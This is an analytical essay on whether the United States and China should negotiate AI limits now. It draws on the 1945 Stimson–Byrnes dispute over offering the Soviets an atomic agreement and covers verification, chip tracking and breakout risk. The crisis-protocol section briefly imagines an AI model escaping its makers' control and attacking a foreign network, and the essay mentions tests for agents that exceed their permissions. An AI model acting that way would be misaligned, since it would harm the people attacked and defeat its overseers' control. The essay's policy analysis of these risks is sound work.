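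The amount of inspection needed also depends on what a cheat could gain. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less checking than a complete ban, since a few hidden bombs matter less to a country that already faces a hundred. A ban on superintelligence would need extensive inspection if one secret project could achieve breakout. Limits on the kinds of AI that both countries already have would need less.

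Their model leaves out domestic politics. In a later book of her own, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from political change within a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The model also assumes that monitoring sometimes misses a violation but never reports one that didn't happen. AI inspectors would probably raise false alarms quite often, and a government that trusted the inspectors too much might end a deal that its rival was keeping.

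## The case for talks before either side is decisively ahead

Most of the people who urged Trump to open AI talks with China in 2026 did not ask for limits on what either country could build. That makes their proposals easier to defend but less relevant to the dispute over timing.

### Who wants limits and who wants dialogue

The day before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, proposed narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks. The two governments could compare how they organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave so that its makers can fix it. They would withhold specialist knowledge of biology and the prompts that extract sensitive data. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, wanted similar exchanges. Castro (2025),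 in *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, thinks the two countries could report incidents and test models together without adopting common laws.

In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler chose military AI as the subject for talks because both countries want to avoid an accidental war. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Stokes and Remler wanted experts to work out what that means in practice and then discuss conventional weapons, including what should happen when one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. They hoped for shared norms on the use of AI but opposed "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation.

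Gewirtz and Sheehan, writing in September 2026, also want dialogue that doesn't seek limits on AI. In their article, which the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo published in abridged translation, they argue that talks with trivial goals would produce photographs and general statements, while talks about strict limits that neither government could verify would fail. In July, Sheehan (2026) called his approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each government would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. He admits that this may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

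Advocates of limits include the Center for American Progress, which wanted the governments to begin discussing a slower pace, and MIRI, which has drafted an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes the *Plan A* scenario, in which both countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. The article says that people who have negotiated with China expect far less.

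Robert Rubin, Treasury Secretary under President Clinton, urged the United States and China to put aside their distrust and learn from Cold War arms control at the Bund Summit in Shanghai in October 2026, according to a commentary in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Cold War arms control included both missile limits and hotlines, and the commentary doesn't mention which he had in mind. Fiji Sun's *AI reshapes global economy, bringing opportunities and governance challenges* (2026) covers only his remarks on productivity and jobs.

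### Agreeing while the outcome is uncertain

A country that doesn't know whether it will end up ahead or behind has a reason to accept rules that protect whoever is behind. Suppose the winner of a race gets a prize worth 1, the loser gets nothing, and racing reduces each country's payoff by 0.1. At even odds, each expects 0.4 from racing, so both would prefer an equal limit that gives each 0.5. Once one country's chance of winning rises above 60%, that country expects more than 0.5 from racing and will refuse an equal limit. The two could still agree on unequal terms, but they would have to negotiate how unequal those terms should be.

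A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research group, argues that if the United States and China are nearly even in AI, they should race less. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, proposes a joint laboratory that would build one model and adapt it separately to each country's politics and values. The two countries would split the computing power for running the model roughly equally, so that neither could run many more copies than the other.

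The strongest objection to early talks is that neither government is uncertain enough about who will win. "We are leading China, and all others," Trump wrote in September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If American and Chinese officials each put their own chance of winning at 70%, neither side will accept an equal limit, although at least one must be wrong. Roussel and colleagues also found that nearly level governments tend to race. Inspections could change that by reducing the fear that the other side will cheat, but someone has to design them first.

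### Building the inspections

Designing inspections can take many years. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but disagreed about how to measure the explosions. Their scientists first measured tests at each other's sites in 1988, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Politics caused much of the delay, but the technical dispute was real. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the two countries also worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data.

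MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), is meant to be ready when leaders decide to act. Scher and colleagues warn that AI will become harder to monitor the longer governments wait, because chips will spread, more companies may learn to make them, and AI may begin to speed up its own development.

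David Sacks disagrees, telling Fox News, "We don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press. That may be a good reason not to sign a treaty today, but it is also a reason to start work on verification. A better objection is that American engineers could design the cameras and chip monitors now without talking to China, and American diplomats could negotiate later from a stronger position. But Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept equipment from a rival's engineers without years of examining it themselves, so some of the work has to be joint and can't start until the governments are talking.

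### A channel before the crisis

Gewirtz and Sheehan argue for a crisis protocol. Their examples, which appear in Prothom Alo's translation, are an American model that escapes its makers' control and attacks a Chinese company's network, and an AI-guided Chinese drone that hits an American ship. Before any such incident, the governments would need to agree on which events to report, whom to contact and how to confirm that nobody had authorised the attack. They would send the first message in writing because Chinese decisions pass through committees, which can study a document and prepare an answer that no single official could give over the phone.

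In their CNAS article, Stokes and Remler acknowledge that Chinese officials often stop using crisis channels when tensions rise. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A written message at least reaches the recipient, who can still choose not to reply. Stokes and Remler answer critics who say that talking accommodates Beijing by arguing that diplomats can also use a channel to warn China how the United States would respond to specific acts.

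The case for a channel with China is strong, but it does little to settle the dispute over when to negotiate, because the United States can set one up and still try to get further ahead. McGuire accepts a safety dialogue on much the same terms.

### Using a lead before it shrinks

Brundage and Werner argued in 2025 that the United States and China should make a deal while they were competing, because the gap between their AI had closed substantially and China would inevitably develop advanced AI even if it stayed behind. A country with an eight-month lead can offer to narrow it in exchange for inspections, but it can't make that offer once its rival has caught up.

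Aschenbrenner also feared that China would erase the lead by theft. But in Situational Awareness he wanted to protect the lead so that the United States could use part of it to make AI safe, and he did not expect a treaty between close rivals to hold. McGuire thinks tighter chip controls could more than double the lead, in which case the United States would get too little in return for it by signing a deal today.

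If Americans can see that their lead is shrinking, so can the Chinese, who may prefer to wait for better terms. The Americans would also have to worry that China would abandon its promises after catching up, which is the commitment problem again, with China as the rising country. An agreement that limited both countries' progress from the start would reduce the danger, but only if each could check what the other was doing.

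### The breakout argument

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments will take the dangers of AI seriously only once they understand how powerful it is becoming. By then they will also understand that a country a few months behind might stay behind forever. Each side will want to cheat and will know that the other does too, so even a government that would prefer to keep the treaty might break it out of fear. He adds that countries have struggled to make climate treaties work, though he considers climate change a dramatically easier problem.

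His footnote on the arms cuts of the 1980s explains why he expects limits on AI to be less stable than limits on nuclear weapons. Suppose two countries each keep 5,000 warheads and one secretly builds another 200. The extra 4% gains it almost nothing, because its rival can still destroy it. If both countries had scrapped all their warheads, the same 200 would give the cheating country a nuclear monopoly.

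A treaty that stopped both countries short of superintelligence would resemble disarmament to near zero weapons, because neither country would have superintelligence and the first to build it might win everything. If automated research ran at ten times today's speed, an inspector who visited every three months could miss as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

The argument is much weaker without an intelligence explosion. At the present rate of progress, a country that cheated for six months would gain a lead about as large as the one the United States has today, which has not let Washington dictate terms to anyone. A small lead could matter more in future because, as Delaney notes, there may still be enormous room to improve algorithms and produce more chips once AI automates AI research.

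Aschenbrenner's solution is a lead too large for a crash programme to close. If China were two years behind, a few months of secret work would not let it overtake the United States, which would have time to investigate a suspected violation. However, China would have no such protection if the United States broke the treaty, so a large American lead would make China more afraid of a breakout.

### What monitoring could find

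Cheating benefits a country only if it can finish before others notice and respond. Scher and colleagues try to make a secret project slower and easier to find.

The draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations anyone can use to train a model. The coalition would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. The ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the draft would allow.

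The low ceiling on training partly addresses the risk of breakout. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. If governments stop well short of the edge, anyone who cheats has further to go, which gives rivals more time to catch them. But the draft lets people keep using existing AI, so a cheat could start with the best model available. By late 2026 that model was much stronger than any available when the draft was written.

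The coalition would enforce the ceiling by tracking chips. Training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. They would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The coalition would gather these chips in monitored data centres and check whether they were running existing models or training new ones.

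By a rough calculation, inspectors could find 99% of China's own chips and still miss enough for a training run a hundred times larger than the ceiling. Those chips are equivalent to about a million H100s, so the missing 1% would equal ten thousand. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a thousand hidden H100s would reach the ceiling in about a month, and ten thousand could complete the larger run in under ten months. Ten thousand would use around 15 megawatts, which would not look suspicious at a large factory.

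Still, ten months is a long time to keep engineers, suppliers and electricity bills secret from a foreign intelligence service. A run of that size might also fall far short of superintelligence. A cheat using hundreds of thousands of chips would find them much harder to hide.

Ideas are harder to monitor than chips because a few researchers can improve an algorithm without a large cluster. Their improvement would then let a hidden cluster do more. The draft would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. These methods would probably work better in the United States than in China, where an engineer who spoke to foreign inspectors could face prison.

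Scher and colleagues think their plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but could become less effective as AI advances. They concede that it would give up the American lead and that inspectors might learn sensitive information, a risk that Coe and Vaynman consider central to arms control. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt forbidden projects, so the treaty would rely partly on the threat of sabotage, as MAIM does. Verification guards against breakout fairly well if superintelligence requires enormous clusters, but poorly if a small team with a better algorithm can build it on hidden chips.

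### Chips for safety

Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation to the 2024 talks, has a more practical objection. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he recalled that the Chinese were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Other Americans fear that Beijing will again try to trade cooperation on safety for access to chips.

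Gewirtz, Sheehan and Singer would all refuse to discuss safety and chips together. Sheehan thinks trading one for the other would fail, because safety is a continuing technical problem and a government that worked on it as a "half-hearted concession" would do it badly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he would have the Americans walk away.

That advice is easy to follow in a technical exchange, where each side learns something without owing anything in return. It would be harder to follow in a negotiation over limits, because China would want something for giving up the race, and chips are the obvious request. The officials in charge may also be tempted to mix the subjects, since Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, who prepared the September AI talks, also negotiate on trade.

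### What Beijing fears

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to The Korea Times. The Center for American Progress describes a CCTV post that many observers took as a statement of China's conditions. The post said the Americans should distinguish "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition and prove that any rules also bind their own companies, starting with Anthropic.

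These are terms for a negotiation, and the post even raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of the second condition, because it has restricted the release of some American models but not Chinese ones. That seems optimistic, since the Trump administration has kept its rules secret and Beijing can't easily check them.

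The director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University replied to Rubin in the Global Times commentary. The director agrees that rivals can accept equal constraints for the sake of survival, but warns that Americans could use "arms control" to "entrench existing technological disparities" and says China will not give up its right to develop advanced technology. The director proposes starting with incident reports, emergency channels, human control over critical systems and tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions. None of these measures would limit how capable either country's AI could become. Liang (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, a column in the state magazine Beijing Review, asks whether the two powers can compete without their rivalry turning into domination.

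State media publish bargaining positions as well as sincere beliefs, but the fear they describe makes sense for a country in second place and would presumably grow with the American lead. It also makes early limits harder to agree on, because China would remain several months behind if both countries stopped where they are. China could more easily accept a ceiling that both countries could reach, but the United States would then have to let China catch up.

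### Whether Beijing shares the concern

Sacks says that China has "already rejected" slowing down, according to the Associated Press. Prothom Alo's translation of Gewirtz and Sheehan mentions a China Daily editorial that accused leading American companies of calling for a slowdown to stop China's progress. Center suspects that Chinese leaders may see an opportunity for Chinese companies to keep selling their AI around the world while Americans argue about whether American AI is safe.

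Chinese companies' safety work is patchy. The Korea Times cites a report by the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did.

There is also evidence that concern about AI risks is growing in China. In July 2026 Xi said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", though he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Concordia found that the number of papers Chinese researchers published each month on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that there was "a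 growing need" for cooperation. Even Center told WVIA that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that the leadership discusses them more openly.

A rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about China's own companies, which it believes it can control. If so, Chinese leaders would like the United States to slow down but may see less need for China to do the same. Bessent made a similar assumption about China in September when he said that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause."

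Sheehan thinks talks would give each government better evidence than public statements do. If Chinese officials claim to test their models for a particular danger, American experts needn't believe them, but can usually tell from a detailed discussion whether the officials have thought hard about it. He admits that officials who understand a danger may still refuse to slow down.

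## Stimson, Byrnes and the atomic bomb in 1945

In September 1945 Henry Stimson wanted President Truman to offer the Soviet Union an agreement on the atomic bomb at once, while James Byrnes wanted to settle the terms of the peace first.

Stimson, the Secretary of War, oversaw the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. He was 77 in the spring of 1945. He was a Republican who had held the same office under President Taft and had been Secretary of State under President Hoover. *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) describes him as a man who hated war and spent much of his career trying to prevent it or limit its violence.

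Byrnes was a Democrat from South Carolina who had served in the Senate and on the Supreme Court, and had run much of the wartime economy for President Roosevelt. In May 1945 he became Truman's personal representative on the committee that advised on atomic policy, and in July he became Secretary of State. He thought of diplomacy as the kind of trading he had done in Congress. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace, 1996) reports that Byrnes once compared negotiating with the Soviets to swapping post offices with other senators.

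### Stimson's master card

Stimson had known for some time that the monopoly would end. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, sent him a memorandum on the danger of a global arms race and the need for international inspection. On 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after Truman became president, Stimson gave him his first full briefing on the bomb. In *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman* (1945), Stimson warned that the United States almost certainly could not remain the only country with the weapon, a passage Wellerstein quotes in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. In the same memo he called the terms on which the United States might share it "a primary question of our foreign relations".

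By mid-May, Stimson was considering what the United States could gain from its monopoly on the bomb. The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, summarises his diary entries from 14 and 15 May. On the 14th he told John McCloy, his assistant secretary, that the United States held a "royal straight flush" in dealing with Moscow, because the Soviets needed American aid and industry and the Americans would soon have a unique weapon. The next day he called the bomb the "master card" of American diplomacy and wondered whether it would be ready by the time Truman met Stalin in July.

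Truman also wanted to wait. On 21 May he told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he would rather not see Stalin and Churchill until July, after the first test. The historian Gar Alperovitz treats this as evidence of "atomic diplomacy", the use of the bomb to extract Soviet concessions. Others, including Robert Maddox and Gabriel Kolko, deny that Truman chose the date to intimidate anyone. Stimson's thinking is much clearer from his diary.

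### The Interim Committee

Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy until Congress could set up a permanent body. According to notes in the National Security Archive's collection, those at its meeting on 31 May discussed whether to tell the Soviets about the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, suggested raising the subject with them in general terms, without details of American production. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked whether the United States might invite two Soviet scientists to watch the first test.

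Byrnes objected that if the Americans told Stalin anything, Stalin would ask to join the partnership. He thought this particularly likely because the United States had already promised to cooperate with Britain. He had a point, since the Soviet Union was an ally too. If it asked for the same treatment, the Americans would have to open negotiations they had not prepared for or refuse an ally directly.

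Byrnes proposed that the United States push ahead with research and production as fast as it could to stay ahead, while making every effort to improve relations with the Soviet Union. The rest of the committee generally agreed. They assumed that the United States could do both at once, but three months later Stimson, the committee's chairman, had decided that it could not. The Trump administration combined chip controls with talks in 2026, much as Byrnes had proposed combining weapons development with diplomacy.

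### The price of partnership

On 6 June Stimson and Truman discussed what the Soviets might give in return for a share in atomic energy. They agreed to say nothing to Moscow until a test had succeeded. According to the National Security Archive, a partnership after that would depend on "the settlement of the Polish, Rumanian, Yugoslavian, and Manchurian problems". This is close to the lead-first strategy, but Truman and Stimson wanted concessions on Europe and Asia, whereas Aschenbrenner wants China to give up the technology itself.

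In July Stimson began to want more from the Soviets in return for information about the bomb. He had gone to Germany for the Potsdam conference, where Truman met Stalin and Churchill, and the repression in the Soviet zone shocked him. In *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, he argued that no world organisation could control atomic energy if one of its leading members was a police state. He also pointed out that an agreement with a dictator might not outlast the dictator. He concluded that the United States should "go slowly" in telling the Soviets anything and look for ways to use its head start to bring about free speech in Russia. He took some hope from the Soviet constitution of 1936, which promised free speech on paper.

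Averell Harriman, the ambassador in Moscow, read the paper and agreed with its account of the problem, but after nearly four years in Russia he was pessimistic about whether the United States could get the Soviets to change their system. Stimson warned Truman that the paper did not contain his "matured opinions". Truman read it and told Stimson that he agreed.

A full report of the successful test reached Stimson at Potsdam on 21 July, and he took it straight to Truman. According to Wellerstein, Churchill noticed that Truman stood up to the Russians much more firmly afterwards and called him "a changed man". The Interim Committee had already decided that Truman should tell Stalin about the bomb if a good opportunity arose, and say that he hoped to discuss its control later. On 24 July Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not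 call it atomic or propose any talks.

### Stimson changes his mind

Stimson had a small heart attack a few days after the bombing of Hiroshima and decided to resign. In mid-August he went to the Adirondacks to rest, and McCloy helped him draft a paper for Truman. They believed the United States had no lasting scientific secret, only the engineering knowledge needed to build a bomb. Chace writes that Stimson now expected that any attempt to use the atomic monopoly to dictate Soviet policy would fail.

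In the covering letter to the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, Stimson withdrew the advice he had given at Potsdam. He still wanted the Soviet Union to become freer, but no longer thought the United States could use the bomb "as a direct lever to produce the change". He thought Soviet leaders would resent a demand for reform so much that they would be less likely to cooperate. He expected reform to be slow and did not want to wait for it.

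Stimson began the memorandum by writing that many people already saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet influence in Europe. He was certain that the Soviet government had noticed. The Soviet Union, unlike Britain, was not a partner in the project. Unless the Americans invited the Soviets to join, Stimson expected the Soviets to begin "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character", if they had not already done so.

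Stimson's advisers thought the Soviets would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb. He considered the exact timing much less important than whether they would be willing partners when they had one. An immediate American offer would be a gamble on Soviet good faith, and he admitted that the Soviets might get the bomb a little sooner as a result. But if the United States went on negotiating about other things with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", he thought Soviet leaders would grow more suspicious and work harder on a bomb of their own. If they built it out of suspicion, they would be much less likely to accept limits afterward. He thought this was the greater risk, because he wanted an agreement that would last forever and not just for five or twenty years.

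In the memorandum's best-known sentence, Stimson wrote that the only way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him. This is hard to defend as advice on dealing with Stalin, but much of Stimson's argument doesn't depend on it. Even an untrustworthy Soviet government might respond to American secrecy by building a bomb faster, and it would have less reason to accept limits once it had one. Trust matters much more to whether the Soviets would have kept an agreement, because Stimson proposed no inspections.

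### What Stimson would have offered

Stimson wanted to approach Moscow directly, after consulting Britain. The United States would offer to stop improving and manufacturing atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would impound the bombs it already had if all three governments promised never to use one in war without the others' consent. They might also share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of atomic energy. France and China could join later, and the United Nations could eventually adopt the arrangement.

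The promise on use would have given Stalin a veto over the use of American atomic bombs. Britain already had such a veto under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, so Stimson was in effect offering the Soviet Union the same terms as America's closest ally.

The Americans would also have given something up under Stimson's halt, because their bomb production was speeding up. In July the Army had expected to have possibly three more bombs ready in September and seven or more in December, according to a telegram that Wellerstein reproduces. But the Soviets would have had to stop before building any bombs, while the United States would have kept its weapons on its own soil, along with the people who knew how to make more. Chinese officials object on similar grounds to AI limits that would freeze both countries where they are.

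Stimson still wanted to use the American lead in diplomacy, but now to get an agreement about the bomb itself instead of concessions on Poland or free speech. He wrote that the world credited the bomb to American initiative and industry, and that this would be "a most potent lever" for getting the Soviets to accept his proposals. He also advised making the offer as soon as "our immediate political considerations" allowed, which left Truman some freedom over the date.

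This makes Stimson a better precedent for Brundage and Werner, who want the United States to bargain while it is still ahead, than for people who think the lead does not matter. He also proposed binding limits, which go much further than a hotline or an exchange between technical experts.

### The bomb in Byrnes's hip pocket

While Stimson was still drafting, McCloy went to Washington and discussed the ideas with Byrnes, who was preparing to negotiate the peace treaties at a foreign ministers' conference in London. Byrnes said that the Soviets would take a long time to reach the stage the Americans were at, and that they were "only sensitive to power". Chace quotes him as saying that with the bomb "in his hip pocket" he was far better placed to come home with "tangible accomplishments", even if he didn't expressly threaten anyone.

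On 4 September Stimson spoke to Byrnes and wrote in his diary that Byrnes was "very much against any attempt to cooperate with Stalin". Stimson told Truman the same day that Byrnes's approach would mean a return to power politics. In his memorandum a week later, Stimson wrote of having the weapon on "our hip", a phrase Chace reads as a criticism of Byrnes.

The two remarks about pockets and hips have shaped Byrnes's reputation, and both reach us through men who disagreed with him. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) give a fuller account of his reasons. On 10 October, Byrnes told the meeting that nobody yet knew enough about atomic energy or the future state of the world to discuss international cooperation, and that "we must first see whether we can work out a decent peace". He recalled that before leaving for London he had "begged"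 Stimson not to recommend mentioning international consultation in Truman's message to Congress. He expected that Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, would cite the message at future meetings and ask to discuss control of the bomb.

Byrnes had a reasonable case for this order. In 1945 the Soviet Union and its former allies were arguing over who would govern Romania and Bulgaria, where Western diplomats could see at least some of what the Soviets did. If the Soviets would not keep an agreement there, the United States had little reason to trust them to stop work on a bomb they could build in secret. The peace treaties would therefore have tested whether a much riskier agreement was worth attempting. McGuire has similar doubts about China.

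But the Soviets would have faced this test while the United States had the bomb. If Stimson was right, the bomb would have made them more suspicious and harder to deal with, and Byrnes would then have taken their behaviour as proof that they could not be trusted with an atomic agreement.

Stimson and Byrnes did not differ much over the size of the American lead. In his 1947 memoir, Byrnes wrote that he had concluded from what scientists and industrialists told him that any other country would need at least seven to ten years to build a bomb, which is well within the range Stimson gave Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and whose views Byrnes said were closest to his own, thought the Soviets might need twenty. Byrnes thought seven years was plenty of time to make peace before discussing the bomb, while Stimson feared what the Soviets would learn about American intentions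 in the meantime.

George Harrison, one of Stimson's closest aides on atomic policy, told the October meeting that he agreed with Byrnes about the timing of international discussions but with Stimson on "ultimate authority", the phrase used in the minutes. Someone could therefore share much of Stimson's thinking about the bomb and still believe September 1945 was too early for talks.

Unlike Aschenbrenner, Byrnes had no offer in mind for later. He wanted the bomb to improve his negotiating position on other matters, and he seems to have put off deciding what to do about the bomb itself until after the peace.

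### The cabinet meeting of 21 September

Stimson went through his memorandum with Truman on 12 September. Truman agreed that "we must take Russia into our confidence" and asked him to present the idea to the cabinet. The cabinet met on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Byrnes was in London, so his deputy, Dean Acheson, attended as acting Secretary of State and supported Stimson.

Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed Stimson, also supported him, as did Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace and the heads of the Labor Department and the Post Office. Navy Secretary James Forrestal led the opposition, which included Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson, Attorney General Tom Clark, and Agriculture Secretary Clinton Anderson. Forrestal called the bomb "the property of the American people" and did not believe the Soviets could be trusted. At the October meeting he asked whether the United States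 was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

Stimson was willing to share the basic science of atomic energy with the Soviets as a gesture of good faith, but not the design of the bomb. Chace writes that the cabinet debate nonetheless turned into one about whether to "give" the Soviets the bomb, and that Acheson thought the discussion "unworthy of the subject". Hardly anyone considered whether the United States should approach Moscow directly, which was the main point of Stimson's plan.

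The supporters were partly to blame for the confusion. Forrestal wrote in his diary that Acheson saw no alternative to giving the Soviets "full information", though Acheson wanted information in return. Forrestal opposed sharing, so his account may be biased, but the distinction between sharing science and sharing designs was hard to explain in one meeting. By the next day, newspapers were reporting that Wallace wanted to reveal the secret of the bomb. Tom Connally, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called for "complete secrecy". According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, polls that month found that about 70% of the public and over 90% of the members of Congress questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries.

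Truman asked those present to send him their views in writing. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson agreed completely with Stimson and pointed out that Stimson's recommendations did not include revealing how to make atomic weapons. He put more weight than Stimson on when the American monopoly would end. He argued that because the monopoly could not last more than twenty years, the United States should try to prevent an arms race even though it would start with an advantage.

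Acheson, in a memorandum now in the *President's Secretary's Files*, called secrecy futile and dangerous and pointed to the moral and political limits on using atomic weapons. These limits were a useful reply to Byrnes, because a weapon the United States could hardly bring itself to use in peacetime would not frighten Soviet diplomats much. Acheson thought the Soviet government would see the joint work of the United States, Britain and Canada as "unanswerable evidence" of a combination against it, and would do all it could to restore the power it had lost. He assured Truman that talks need not reveal much more than the United States had already published. In August the government had released an official account of the physics and general methods behind the bomb.

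### What Truman decided

On 3 October Truman sent Congress a message on atomic energy (Truman Library, 1945). Acheson's assistant drafted the opening paragraphs, and some of the language comes from Stimson and Acheson. Stimson had written that, without the bomb, Soviet-American relations could have waited for "the slow progress of time". Truman told Congress that the country could no longer rely on that slow progress. He warned of "a desperate armament race" and called for international arrangements to give up the bomb if possible. He said discussions could not safely wait until the United Nations was ready.

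His proposal was more modest. He would begin talks with Britain and Canada, and then approach "other nations". He did not mention the Soviet Union. The talks would not cover how to manufacture a bomb, and he did not offer to stop making bombs or to impound those the United States had. In much of the message, he asked Congress to create a commission that would take over the atomic plants and continue the research. At a news conference that day, he left the question of controlling atomic energy in wartime to a later message, according to the Truman Library's *President's News Conference*.

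Five days later Truman told reporters at a lake in Tennessee that scientists everywhere already understood the theory, but that the United States would keep its engineering knowledge to itself. If other countries caught up, he said, "they will have to do it on their own hook". When a reporter asked whether the bomb was one cause of the trouble with Russia, Truman denied it and blamed the difficulty of translation. Stimson's whole case rested on the view that it was. In the Truman Library's transcript, Truman also puts the Secretary of State in charge of the talks with Britain and Canada.

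That put Byrnes in charge of the policy. Two days later he told Forrestal and Patterson that he would plead with the president not to push consultation. *Byrnes, the Soviets, and the American Atomic Monopoly* (2012), a chapter in a history of the bombings, finds that Truman drifted towards domestic affairs in these months and left foreign policy largely to Byrnes, though he never formally decided to.

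OSTI concludes that neither man prevailed. Truman accepted Stimson's aim of international control and announced it sooner than Byrnes wanted. But Truman did not make the prompt, direct offer to Moscow that Stimson had asked for. In practice, the United States kept building bombs while it put off talking to the Soviets about them, which was much closer to what Byrnes had recommended in May.

Truman spoke about the bomb again in New York on 27 October. *New weapon emphasises need for evercloser friendship among nations* (1945), a report in the Taranaki Daily News of New Zealand, ends with his appeal to the Americans, Russians, British, French and Chinese to keep working together. He also said the United States regarded its possession of the bomb as "a sacred trust". Acheson had warned him a month earlier that if the United States declared itself a trustee for the world, the Soviets would take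 it as "an outright policy of exclusion".

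## How each view fared from the London conference to the Soviet bomb

Byrnes expected the atomic bomb to make Soviet leaders more willing to compromise over the peace settlement. Stimson thought it would make them more suspicious, and that a secret arms race would follow unless Washington made a direct offer soon.

Byrnes tried his approach at the foreign ministers' conference in London, which opened on 11 September 1945, the date on Stimson's memorandum. Nobody tried Stimson's approach, so historians can judge it only from what Stalin did and said at the time.

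### No concessions in London

The ministers of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China met to prepare peace treaties with the countries that had fought alongside Germany. Their worst dispute was over Romania and Bulgaria, which had pro-Soviet governments. Byrnes and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, refused to discuss a treaty with either country until its government became more democratic, and Molotov defended both governments. According to OSTI, Molotov asked Byrnes at one tense moment whether he had an "atomic bomb in his side pocket".

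Stalin directed Molotov by telegram, and *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will* (Pechatnov, 1999) quotes their messages from Stalin's archive. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania. The next day he added that the Soviet side should not be afraid if the conference ended without decisions. On 21 September, the day Truman's cabinet debated Stimson's memorandum, Stalin rebuked Molotov for letting France and China join the discussion of all the treaties. Molotov then demanded that the two countries stop taking part, and the talks stalled over procedure. By 27 September Stalin wanted "complete adamancy" and was content to see the conference fail, because he thought Byrnes would be blamed. The conference ended a few days later without even a final communiqué.

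Pechatnov thinks Stalin was deliberately tough because he saw this as the best way to devalue the bomb. David Holloway, a historian who used Soviet archives for his book *Stalin and the Bomb*, agrees. In *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, an interview for the television history series *American Experience*, he says Stalin saw the bombing as partly aimed at the Soviet Union and believed that one concession would only bring demands for more.

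However, none of the London telegrams that Pechatnov quotes mentions the bomb, and Stalin had other reasons to keep control of Romania. He would probably have refused to give it up even without the bomb. The conference is therefore good evidence that the bomb did not soften Soviet diplomacy, but weaker evidence for Stimson's fear that the bomb would harden it.

Stalin did not get what he wanted either. The Americans and British refused him a trusteeship over Tripolitania, in what is now Libya, and a larger role in the occupation of Japan. The bomb may have helped Truman refuse an earlier request. On 16 August Stalin had asked him to accept a Soviet landing on Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands. Truman said no, and Stalin called off the landing two days before it was due. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, credits Hiroshima with giving Truman the confidence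 to refuse.

But Stalin had no troops on Hokkaido, whereas his army already occupied Romania and Bulgaria. Byrnes needed him to give up something he already had, which is usually harder to achieve than stopping a rival from taking it.

### Why the monopoly won so little

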